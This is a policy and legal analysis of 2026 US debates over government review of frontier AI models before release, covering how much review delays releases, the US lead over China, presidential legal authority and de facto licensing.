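White House officials described three camps to Politico after the cancellation. Sacks wanted the government to leave developers alone so they could compete with China. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a voluntary first look at new models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them.

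Some of Trump's most loyal allies outside the White House wanted much more than the draft offered. Three days before the planned signing, Axios published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon and the activist Amy Kremer. They compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and asked for mandatory testing and government approval before companies deployed potentially dangerous models. They also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. The draft gave the government no approval power.

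A conservative group called Humans First organised the letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the signatories included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The day after the cancellation, the institute published its poll showing strong Republican support for testing before release. The letter and the poll are therefore not independent signs of Republican opinion.

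Other surveys had similar results, though. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), also from an advocacy group, found that 77% of 750 Republican voters supported testing advanced systems for national security risks before release. Fox News, which has no such campaign to promote, asked registered voters whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public.

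A 2025 Gallup survey came closest to covering the drawbacks of delay. In it, 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But Gallup did not ask about falling behind China, which voters who accept slower progress in general might not accept.

### How much a review delays releases

The case against review on grounds of competition has three steps:

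1. Government review delays the release of American models.
2. The delay shrinks America's lead over China.
3. A smaller lead makes Americans less secure.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, called testing before release "a reasonable idea" but thought it might greatly reduce innovation and speed (Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

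Neil Chilson's observation that developers once released six models in three months makes it possible to estimate the delay. That is a rate of two models a month. If every model went through review, the average number under review at any moment would be:

**models under review = releases per month × length of review in months**

| Length of review | Models under review at once | Delay to each release | Releases per month once the delay has passed |
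|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 2 |
| 14 days (the industry's request) | About 1 | 14 days | 2 |
| 30 days (the June 2026 order) | 2 | 30 days | 2 |
| 90 days (the May 2026 draft) | 6 | 90 days | 2 |

The last column does not change, because a steady delay postpones every release by the same amount. Suppose developers finish one model on the 1st and another on the 16th of each month, and 30-day reviews begin in January. The first model comes out on 31 January instead of 1 January, and the second on 15 February instead of 16 January. Customers go without a new model for a month and then get two a month again, each a month late. With 90-day reviews, the initial gap lasts three months.

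The number of releases does fall if the government has too few testers. Suppose two models arrive each month, the testers can finish only one, and developers must wait for the result before releasing a model. Releases drop from two a month to one, and the queue grows by one model a month. After a year, twelve models are waiting, and a developer that submits another will wait about a year for its turn.

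Under the June 2026 order, a shortage of testers should lead to unfinished tests rather than a long queue, because the window closes after 30 days at most. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified the same weakness in a separate proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, which would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A queue could still form at two other steps, deciding whether a model is covered and agreeing on the trusted partners, because the order sets no deadline for either.

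Developers might also respond to a long review by skipping versions. If a company improves its model every two months, its next version would be ready before a 90-day review of the current one ended, and it might never release the current one. A 30-day review would give it less reason to skip a version.

These figures probably overstate the burden of the June order. Many of the models in Chilson's count may have been too weak at hacking to qualify, and a company can decline to take part. A review also adds less delay if the developer would have waited anyway. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). A 30-day government review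 could take place during those six weeks without delaying the release further.

Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and CSIS confirms that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release. This weakens his case against the draft, because the more testing companies already allowed, the less delay the order could add. He could consistently object to the length of the 90-day window, or to duplicate tests by more agencies, but not to review before release as something new.

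In other respects the 30-day figure understates the possible delay. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) pointed out that the trusted partners' period of early access is usually added to those 30 days.

Officials can also delay releases without using the order. Less than four weeks after Trump signed it, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The White House had earlier stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. An open-ended request may be worse for a developer planning a launch than a fixed one-month wait.

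The first step is therefore true of any developer that takes part and would otherwise have released sooner. A 30-day review delays each model by at most a month, provided the government has enough testers and officials keep to the limit.

### How large the lead is

Whether a month's delay matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. In May 2026, a member of the president's council of science advisers predicted that Chinese models, among others, would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Tech Policy Press. If the lead was six months, a 90-day delay would use up half of it and a 30-day delay a sixth. However, this was one adviser's forecast about hacking, so it does not measure the lead in AI as a whole.

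The American advantage appears larger in computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

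Reviewing finished models does not close that gap, because Huawei's chip production does not increase while a government laboratory reviews an American model. But the comparison covers only two sites, not two countries, and Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by learning from American models.

How much Chinese developers learn from distillation is disputed. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed American official, Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common in the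 industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

A review shortens the American lead by less if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because they cannot easily distil a model that only its developer and the government can use. Suppose an American model would come out 180 days before its Chinese equivalent, and a review delays it by 30 days. If the Chinese developer works independently, the lead shrinks to 150 days. If it cannot finish without the American model's output, its release also slips by 30 days and the lead stays at 180. If distillation is one factor among several, the lead shrinks by somewhere between zero and 30 days. Officials who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason to fear a short review.

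Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that someone could sincerely worry about the "compounding cost" of slowing American developers. The delays would compound if each one also held back work on the next model, for example because the developer lost revenue or learned less from its customers. Otherwise, if every American model came out 30 days late, the lead would be 30 days smaller after the tenth model, just as it was after the first.

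The effect of a delay depends mostly on whether it slows research inside the company. Developers can often use a model to help build the next one before releasing it. But the unpublished framework reportedly limits which employees can use a model under review. If those limits kept a developer's researchers from using their best model, even a 30-day review could slow work on the next one. That is a stronger reason to change the conditions of the review than to abandon it.

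Frazier and Rozenshtein also pointed out that a company that participates ships later than one that does not. The delay could seriously hurt that company, but if an American rival wins its customers, the United States has not lost ground to China.

### What a lead does for security

A lead in hacking ability gives American defenders time to repair flaws before a hostile government has a model that can find them. The president's science adviser concluded that the country should strengthen its own systems rather than constrain its companies, and much of the June 2026 order does that.

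But the review can use up some of the defenders' time. Its 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners, which may include the companies that have to write the patches. Under the May draft, those companies could have waited 90 days, half of the six months in the adviser's forecast. That was hard to justify even for someone concerned only with cyber defence, unless the government could use the time to do something the partners could not. A month is easier to justify, and officials could shorten it by bringing in the partners as soon as they know from the first tests what a model can do.

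Supporters of review reply that America can also lose its lead through theft or misuse. A hostile government that steals a model's weights gains the model's abilities at once, however far behind its own developers are. A criminal who gets past a model's safeguards can misuse it without needing a Chinese equivalent. The White House's June order makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". A senior official told Politico that the first look was meant to keep "bad actors" from misusing new models.

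This reply is persuasive about models like Mythos, but it does not by itself support government review. Testing a model's hacking ability does not make its weights harder to steal, and giving officials access creates another place they could be stolen from, though the order calls for precautions against this. A review protects the lead only if it prompts the developer to fix weak safeguards or gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model can exploit.

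On his podcast in May, Sacks said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public, though he accepted that concerns about such models were legitimate. His argument depends on every capable developer continuing to withhold them, including those under commercial pressure to release. By July 2026 the companies seemed less confident that they could manage the danger alone. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the option of slowing down at some point, with support from a third party.

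A lack of settled rules can also slow AI down. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that large companies might hesitate to use the newest models if they could not tell whether this exposed them to serious risks. Before the May cancellation, a technology industry source told Axios it was unclear whether a developer that gave the US government early access could still share the model with allies who wanted to run their own tests. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that this was still unclear in October because the administration had not published the framework. Britain's AI Security Institute did examine GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so at least one ally was still getting early access to some models.

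### Trump's statements from May to November 2026

Trump's public remarks varied on whether AI was dangerous, but his concern about China hardly changed. On 21 May he spoke of the American lead and the jobs AI was bringing, and treated the draft as an obstacle to both. The order he signed on 2 June says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later the company leaders signed his accord on safety controls, and on 4 October he announced the task force. His remark and these actions don't necessarily conflict, since a president can dismiss the risk of human extinction and still worry about hackers. But officials trying to work out how much delay he would tolerate had little evidence.

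In May, Trump refused to do anything that might get in the way of the United States' lead over China. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China. This change allows for a safety measure that causes only a short delay.

On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A voluntary review of up to 30 days is compatible with both statements, unlike the mandatory approval that Bannon and his fellow signatories had requested in May.

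## Whether the president has the legal authority

The June 2026 order offers developers a review that they can decline, so it raises few questions about presidential power. The legal disputes are about orders that compel companies to act, limit what they can publish, or override state laws.

### The steel seizure test

Courts still judge presidential power by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The most influential opinion in the case was a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson wrote that broad and undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers".

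Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* explains that Jackson's test depends on what Congress has done. The president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. Authority is weakest when the president defies the express or implied will of Congress, and can then rest only on the president's own constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

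Truman lost partly because Congress had given him other ways to respond. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1947 labour law, which Congress had passed over his veto, would have let him order the strikers back to work for 80 days. The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, also had a procedure for taking over property, but the government's lawyers told the Court it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

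Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) weakens the argument that the slowness of Congress justifies executive action on AI. The country was at war and faced a threatened steel shortage, yet most of the justices refused to treat urgency as a source of presidential power. But the decision does not forbid a president from acting quickly under an existing law, as Biden said he was doing in 2023.

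### The Defense Production Act's power to ask questions

The 2023 order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require reports on large models. That section, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information and reports from any person, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of how well American industry can support national defence.

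Under the section, an official has to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government has to be sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Companies can ask the government to keep their answers confidential. Someone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

Critics called the use of this power on AI a stretch. Neil Chilson argued against it before a House subcommittee in March 2024, at a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain weapons and supplies, not to supervise a new technology. They also argued that a survey normally covers an industry at one point in time, while Biden wanted continuing reports, including on models that companies only planned to build. Finally, they argued that safety test results show how a product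 might be misused, not whether industry can supply the armed forces.

Defenders first pointed to the text, which mentions reports as well as studies and sets no limit on how often the president can ask. The Commerce Department had used the section for decades to make companies answer surveys about defence supply chains. When the department proposed a detailed AI reporting rule in September 2024, it argued that the military and its contractors were building AI into their equipment, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and safe from theft. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

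The defenders have the better argument for most of what Biden requested. The location of a large computing cluster and the security of a model's weights are facts about industrial capacity that no other agency had. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a model could use deception or influence events, because a court could question their relevance to defence production. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

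If the Act covers the reports, Biden acted with Congress's authorisation, which is when Jackson thought a president's power was strongest. If it does not, the duty to report has no legal basis, since a president has no general power to make private companies answer questions.

### Whether the reporting power is in force

The power still exists, but most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress has always made the Act temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025. The latest extension is a single sentence in a stopgap spending law that replaces 30 September with 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

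The reporting power might outlast the rest of the Act. Section 705 lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act lapsed on 11 December, that period would run until December 2028. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not include section 705 in its list of the few sections that do not expire. The information also has to serve the administration or enforcement of the Act, which would be hard to show if there were little left to administer. A company that received a new demand for AI reports after a lapse would have a good argument for refusing.

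A pending bill would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for it in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let a president require companies to prioritize government contracts only in a declared emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

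No current order uses section 705 to collect reports on AI models. A president could issue one while the Act remains in force, and would probably have a stronger case than Biden had, because tests now show that models can break into realistic networks.

The Trump administration has also read "national defence" very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. The pipeline money relied on a presidential finding that natural gas capacity is critical to defence operations. These grants came under the part of the Act that funds companies, not the part that lets the government question them. Still, an administration that calls a gas pipeline a defence need could hardly deny that a model able to attack military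 suppliers is a defence matter. Grabow (2026), in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, would instead conclude that presidents of both parties have stretched the Act too far.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The 2023 order's rules on foreign cloud customers relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act's emergency powers cover only transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, and the threat must come mainly from abroad. Trump had used the same act on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to order rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and Biden added the reports on AI training.

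In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited the statute in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about Trump's tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then taxed imports from nearly every country. The statute lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that this included taxing it. Six of the nine justices disagreed, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those two words "cannot bear such weight".

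The cloud rules are fairly secure under the Court's reasoning. The statute lists nine things a president can do to a foreign transaction, including investigating, regulating and prohibiting it. The Court objected that raising revenue is a different kind of power from all nine. Checking who a foreign customer is and what they are training fits "investigate", and refusing to serve them fits "prohibit". The Court also described the list as covering measures against "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fairly describes an American cloud company with customers abroad.

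The ruling is much less helpful to a president who wants to use emergency powers over AI within the United States. Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas and sells it to American hospitals. The danger does not come mainly from abroad, and no foreigner has an obvious interest in the transaction. The government might point out that a foreign fund owns 2% of the company. That could justify freezing the fund's shares, but if the government used it to control the company's research, it would be claiming a large power from a small phrase, much as it did with the tariffs.

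Since 1988 the statute has also barred presidents from using it to block trade in publications and other "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The exception does not affect the cloud rules, because renting out computers is not publishing, but it could protect a developer that posts a model's weights online for anyone in the world to download.

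### Major questions and the end of deference

Roberts gave a second reason for rejecting the tariffs, the major questions doctrine. Judges who apply it require clear authorisation from Congress when the executive branch claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court used it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing electricity generation away from coal, and in 2023 to stop Biden from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt.

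Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of Roberts's opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the ruling as leaving some issues unresolved. The three justices who applied the doctrine refused to make exceptions for emergencies or foreign affairs, both of which a president would probably cite to justify action on AI.

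The doctrine has more than three supporters on the court. Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented in the tariff case, but all three had joined the decisions of 2022 and 2023. Kavanaugh thinks the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A federal licence for AI models sold to Americans would be a domestic matter, so as many as six justices might demand a clear statute.

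Whether the doctrine applies depends on the power a president claims as well as the importance of the industry. AI is an enormous business, but requiring a handful of developers to file reports would not change what they can build or sell. Section 705 also explicitly grants the power to obtain information, and officials have long used it. That power does not include prohibiting conduct, so the section could not support a rule requiring permission to release a model.

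Another change came in June 2024, while the Commerce Department was still working on its reporting rule. For 40 years, under a case called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still consider an agency's expertise.

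Before *Loper Bright*, the Commerce Department would have had to show only that its reading of section 705 was reasonable, but now it would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one. The ruling weakens the department's position less than it might elsewhere, because the Court accepted that Congress sometimes deliberately gives officials discretion. Section 705 contains the words "in his discretion", so a judge would mainly have to decide the limits of that discretion. An agency that claimed a licensing power under an old, unclear statute would have a much harder time.

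### The order against state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 order, which *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI*, targets states instead of companies. Besides creating the task force of government lawyers, it required the Commerce Department to publish a list of state AI laws the department considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose part of their funding from a $42 billion federal programme to extend broadband, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.

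The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The order cited Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems as an example of the problem.

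The main objection is that only Congress can displace state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state laws but gives no such status to a president's orders. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made this objection days before Trump signed the order. The Supreme Court applied Jackson's test to a similar claim of presidential power in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain foreign prisoners, to comply with an international court's ruling. The justices held that he could not impose that duty on the states on his own, even though the United States had signed the treaty that the international court applied.

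The order's drafters seem to have understood the problem, because the order does not cancel any state law. Each of its mechanisms relies on legal authority from outside the order, and that authority is stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

The president's legal authority is strongest for the lawsuits, because the Attorney General can already ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. But the judge decides whether to strike down the law, and the order doesn't strengthen the legal argument for doing so. One theory in the order is that state AI laws burden trade between states. In 2023, the Supreme Court made that theory harder to use when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

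The regulators are in a weaker position. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress gave it. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and a model that screens job applicants is not obviously a form of either. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to stop all states from passing their own rules on internet providers, because the agency had given up the authority it needed. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not expect a court to defer to a broad reading of its powers over AI. The FTC could more easily issue a policy statement, but it would not bind states.

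Conditions on grants have the most doubtful legal basis. Congress controls federal spending, and a president cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. In his first term Trump tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that he lacked that power. The December order tells agencies to act only as far as the law allows, which makes it hard to challenge until an agency withholds a state's money.

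In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging the Colorado law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument does not depend on Trump's order, so the case does not test whether a president can override a state.

Under Jackson's test, the order is weakest where it tries to achieve by itself what Congress declined to do. After the Senate's vote in July 2025, an attempt to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill also failed, shortly before Trump signed the order. This history does not forbid the order, because a rejected proposal is not a law, but it does make it hard to argue that Congress silently agreed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. A law setting that standard would settle the question.

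### Free speech and the publication of models

If the president lacks authority, Congress could grant it by statute, but a First Amendment objection would remain because the amendment protects free speech from Congress too. The objection is strongest against a rule that requires developers to get permission before publishing a model. Courts call this a prior restraint and almost never allow it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

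It is unclear whether a model counts as speech. The nearest cases are about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A panel of appeals judges ruled in 1999 that requiring a licence was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the judges decided. Another appeals court held in 2000 that code is protected speech.

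Unlike code, model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything. People who want weights protected as speech reply that few people can read a musical score, which is still expression. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but let the government restrict it because of what it did when someone ran it. That approach would probably allow a narrow limit on a model that had demonstrated dangerous abilities, but would be much less likely to allow a licence requirement for every frontier model.

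In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information. The ruling shows that a judge might block publication when the danger is severe, so the government would have a serious argument for stopping a developer from releasing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. It would still have to act before anyone else released a similar model.

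If customers can use a model only through the developer's computers, restricting it is less like censorship, because the company is selling a service. Developers could still argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not ready to accept that argument for a chatbot's replies.

Requiring companies to file reports raises a smaller free-speech problem. Courts generally let the government require factual information, particularly when officials keep it confidential. But in 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation, partly because complying meant taking positions on controversial subjects. A company's judgment of whether its model could influence events is closer to opinion than a count of training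 operations, which is plainly factual.

Trump's December 2025 order applied this argument to state laws by telling the Commerce Department to identify those that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. If the government wins broad protection for AI companies against state disclosure rules, those companies could cite the same precedent against a federal reporting requirement.

### How strong each kind of action is

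| Action | Likely legal basis | Main weakness | Footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer's consent and the agencies' existing duties | Congress has to fund it, and pressure could make consent meaningless | Strong |
| Compulsory reporting | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | No court has approved its use on AI, and the Act is about to expire | Fairly strong for computing power and security, weaker for broader safety tests |
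| A licence to release a model | Export law for foreign users, and no clear statute for Americans | The major questions doctrine and free speech | Strong for many exports, weak at home |
| A halt to training | No general statute | Close to the steel seizure | Very weak outside a war or an attack in progress |

Voluntary testing needs the least authority because nobody has to take part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the June 2026 order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. If those incentives became punishments, a court might stop treating the programme as voluntary. The Defense Production Act could also help. Its power to arrange voluntary agreements with industry does not expire, unlike section 705, and can protect companies from antitrust claims when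 they coordinate with each other.

The federal government can require export licences because Congress passed a statute for that purpose in 2018. Under the Commerce Department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even in California, can count as an export to that person's country. This helps explain how the department could tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The rules generally do not cover technology that is already public, so they give the government little control over model weights that anyone can download.

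The president has no obvious legal power to halt an AI training run. The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, which might have included a developer's computers, but Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953. The Act still lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work, so officials could in theory fill a data centre with military jobs until it had no room for training. A judge would probably reject this as a pretext, because the power exists to get the government's work done rather than to block other work.

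The president would have a stronger legal case during a war or an attack. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close facilities for wire communication. A lawyer could argue that this includes a data centre connected to the internet, though no court has decided the question. A president would also have a better claim to act under the Constitution alone if a model were already attacking military networks. A forecast that the next model might be dangerous would not be enough, since the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills despite his forecast that a strike would endanger national defense.

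### Who changed sides

In 2023 and 2024, many Republicans objected that Congress never intended the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to be used as Biden was using it, to get reports from AI companies. In July 2025, Republicans in Congress gave the Act another $1 billion and, Roll Call reported, did not specify in the law how to spend it. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude. That would have been a far more forceful use of the Act than Biden's.

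Trump's position on AI has changed, but the change is easy to exaggerate. After denouncing Biden's controls on AI, he signed an order in June 2026 that Arnold & Porter called his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight. That order requires nothing of developers, so Trump could support it and still think Biden's reporting requirement was unlawful. His complaint about Biden is harder to reconcile with the order to Anthropic ten days later.

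Some advocates of stricter AI rules have moved the other way. The AI Now Institute, which has long pressed for tougher regulation of the largest companies, now urges Congress to rein in Trump's orders. This need not be inconsistent, because the institute objects to subsidies for data centres and attacks on state laws. But anyone who defends a broad reading of the Defense Production Act to require safety reports has to accept that the next president can use the same reading for coal.

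On the Supreme Court, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against both Biden's student debt plan and Trump's tariffs. The other six each voted for one and against the other, although the cases involved different statutes and the dissenters in each gave legal reasons. Outside the Court, Chilson and Adam Thierer have been fairly consistent on federal control of developers, since they criticised both the 2023 order and the Anthropic shutdown.

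Jackson had faced the same charge of inconsistency. As attorney general in 1941, he had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory shut down by a strike, and Truman's lawyers cited it to justify taking the steel mills. Jackson thought the cases were different, but added that his earlier advocacy would not bind him as a judge.

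## When voluntary review becomes compulsory in practice

Officials can ask a company to do something they have no legal power to require, and the company may be afraid to refuse. Critics of the May 2026 draft feared that its voluntary review would become de facto licensing, which companies could not in practice refuse even though it was legally voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, agreed that a voluntary programme could become the template for a compulsory one.

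### How de facto licensing differs from a licence

A licence is legal permission. A company that sells a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) breaks the law, and a court can order it to stop. An applicant knows who decides and by what standard, and it can challenge a refusal in court.

A purchasing condition, such as Trump's July 2025 order on ideological neutrality in AI models, covers only what the government buys.

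Informal pressure has no written rule behind it and can be hard to tell from persuasion. An official who shows a developer evidence of a dangerous flaw may simply convince it to delay a release. The Supreme Court had to distinguish the two in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what the distributor had done about the lists. The distributor stopped supplying the books. The Court treated the commission's conduct as censorship, although the distributor had technically been free to ignore the letters.

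A voluntary programme or regular informal requests become de facto licensing when developers plan every release around them and none can realistically refuse.

| | Source of the demand | What a developer loses by refusing | How it can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A statute or regulation | The legal right to release its model | Appeal to a court |
| Purchasing condition | The terms of a contract | Federal sales | Sell to other customers |
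| Informal pressure | A request from officials | Perhaps only goodwill | Refuse and see what happens |
| De facto licensing | A programme or repeated requests that are voluntary on paper | More than it can afford | Prove to a court that officials coerced it |

A developer can feel compelled without receiving a threat. Suppose a review costs *C* in delayed sales, and refusing it carries a probability *p* of retaliation that would cost the company *L*. Accepting the review is cheaper if:

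**p × L > C**

If the review costs a developer $100 million and officials could only cancel an $80 million contract, the developer should refuse even if it is certain to lose the contract. If officials could also drive away other customers, costing the developer $2 billion, it should accept when it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5%. Federal contracts may therefore matter less than the other harm officials can do to a company.

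### What the June 2026 disclaimer can prevent

Frontier developers want many things from the government besides contracts, including export licences, data centre permits and relief from state AI laws. A company that declines a review might worry about being denied any of them. Even if today's officials never retaliate, a later president will inherit their tests and arrangements with developers, and could make participation legally mandatory.

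A voluntary arrangement on AI has become partly compulsory before. In July 2023, seven AI companies gave President Biden voluntary commitments on testing. About three months later, his executive order made it compulsory to report test results.

Ropes & Gray described another route that requires no further government action. If most developers join a voluntary programme, joining can become the "standard of care", the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. Suppose a hacker uses a model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted. An insurer might ask the same question before selling the developer a policy. The law firm compared this with California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which could influence what other buyers expect.

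The June 2026 order's clause against mandatory licensing blocks the most direct route to compulsory review. If the NSA told a developer not to release a new model until it passed the classified benchmark, the agency could not cite Section 3 of the order as its authority, and the developer's lawyers could quote the clause in response. The clause also makes a reversal politically harder, since Trump would have to contradict his own order.

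But the clause covers only licensing, preclearance and permits. It does not stop the Pentagon from preferring suppliers that took part in the review, or a senior official from phoning a chief executive. It also does not affect other statutes, so it did not protect Anthropic when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos ten days after the signing.

A promise that no agency would hold a refusal against a developer, in contracts or anything else, would answer more of the objection. A later president could withdraw that promise too, but until then a developer could cite it if an official pressured the company to agree to a review.

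### The limits on access to Mythos

In late April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic wanted to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos, for a total of about 120. White House officials objected on security grounds, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model.

Officials issued no formal rule, so Anthropic had no decision to appeal. A proper licensing authority would also find it hard to justify the worry about computing power. The FDA, for example, cannot refuse to approve a safe drug just because federal hospitals want to keep the supply for themselves.

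It is less clear that the White House forced Anthropic to do something it opposed. The company had already chosen to restrict Mythos because it feared misuse, so the officials' security argument may have persuaded it. But Anthropic was then in court against the Pentagon and had good reason to avoid a second dispute. The objection probably did not last, since Breaking Defense put the number of participants at 150 in June.

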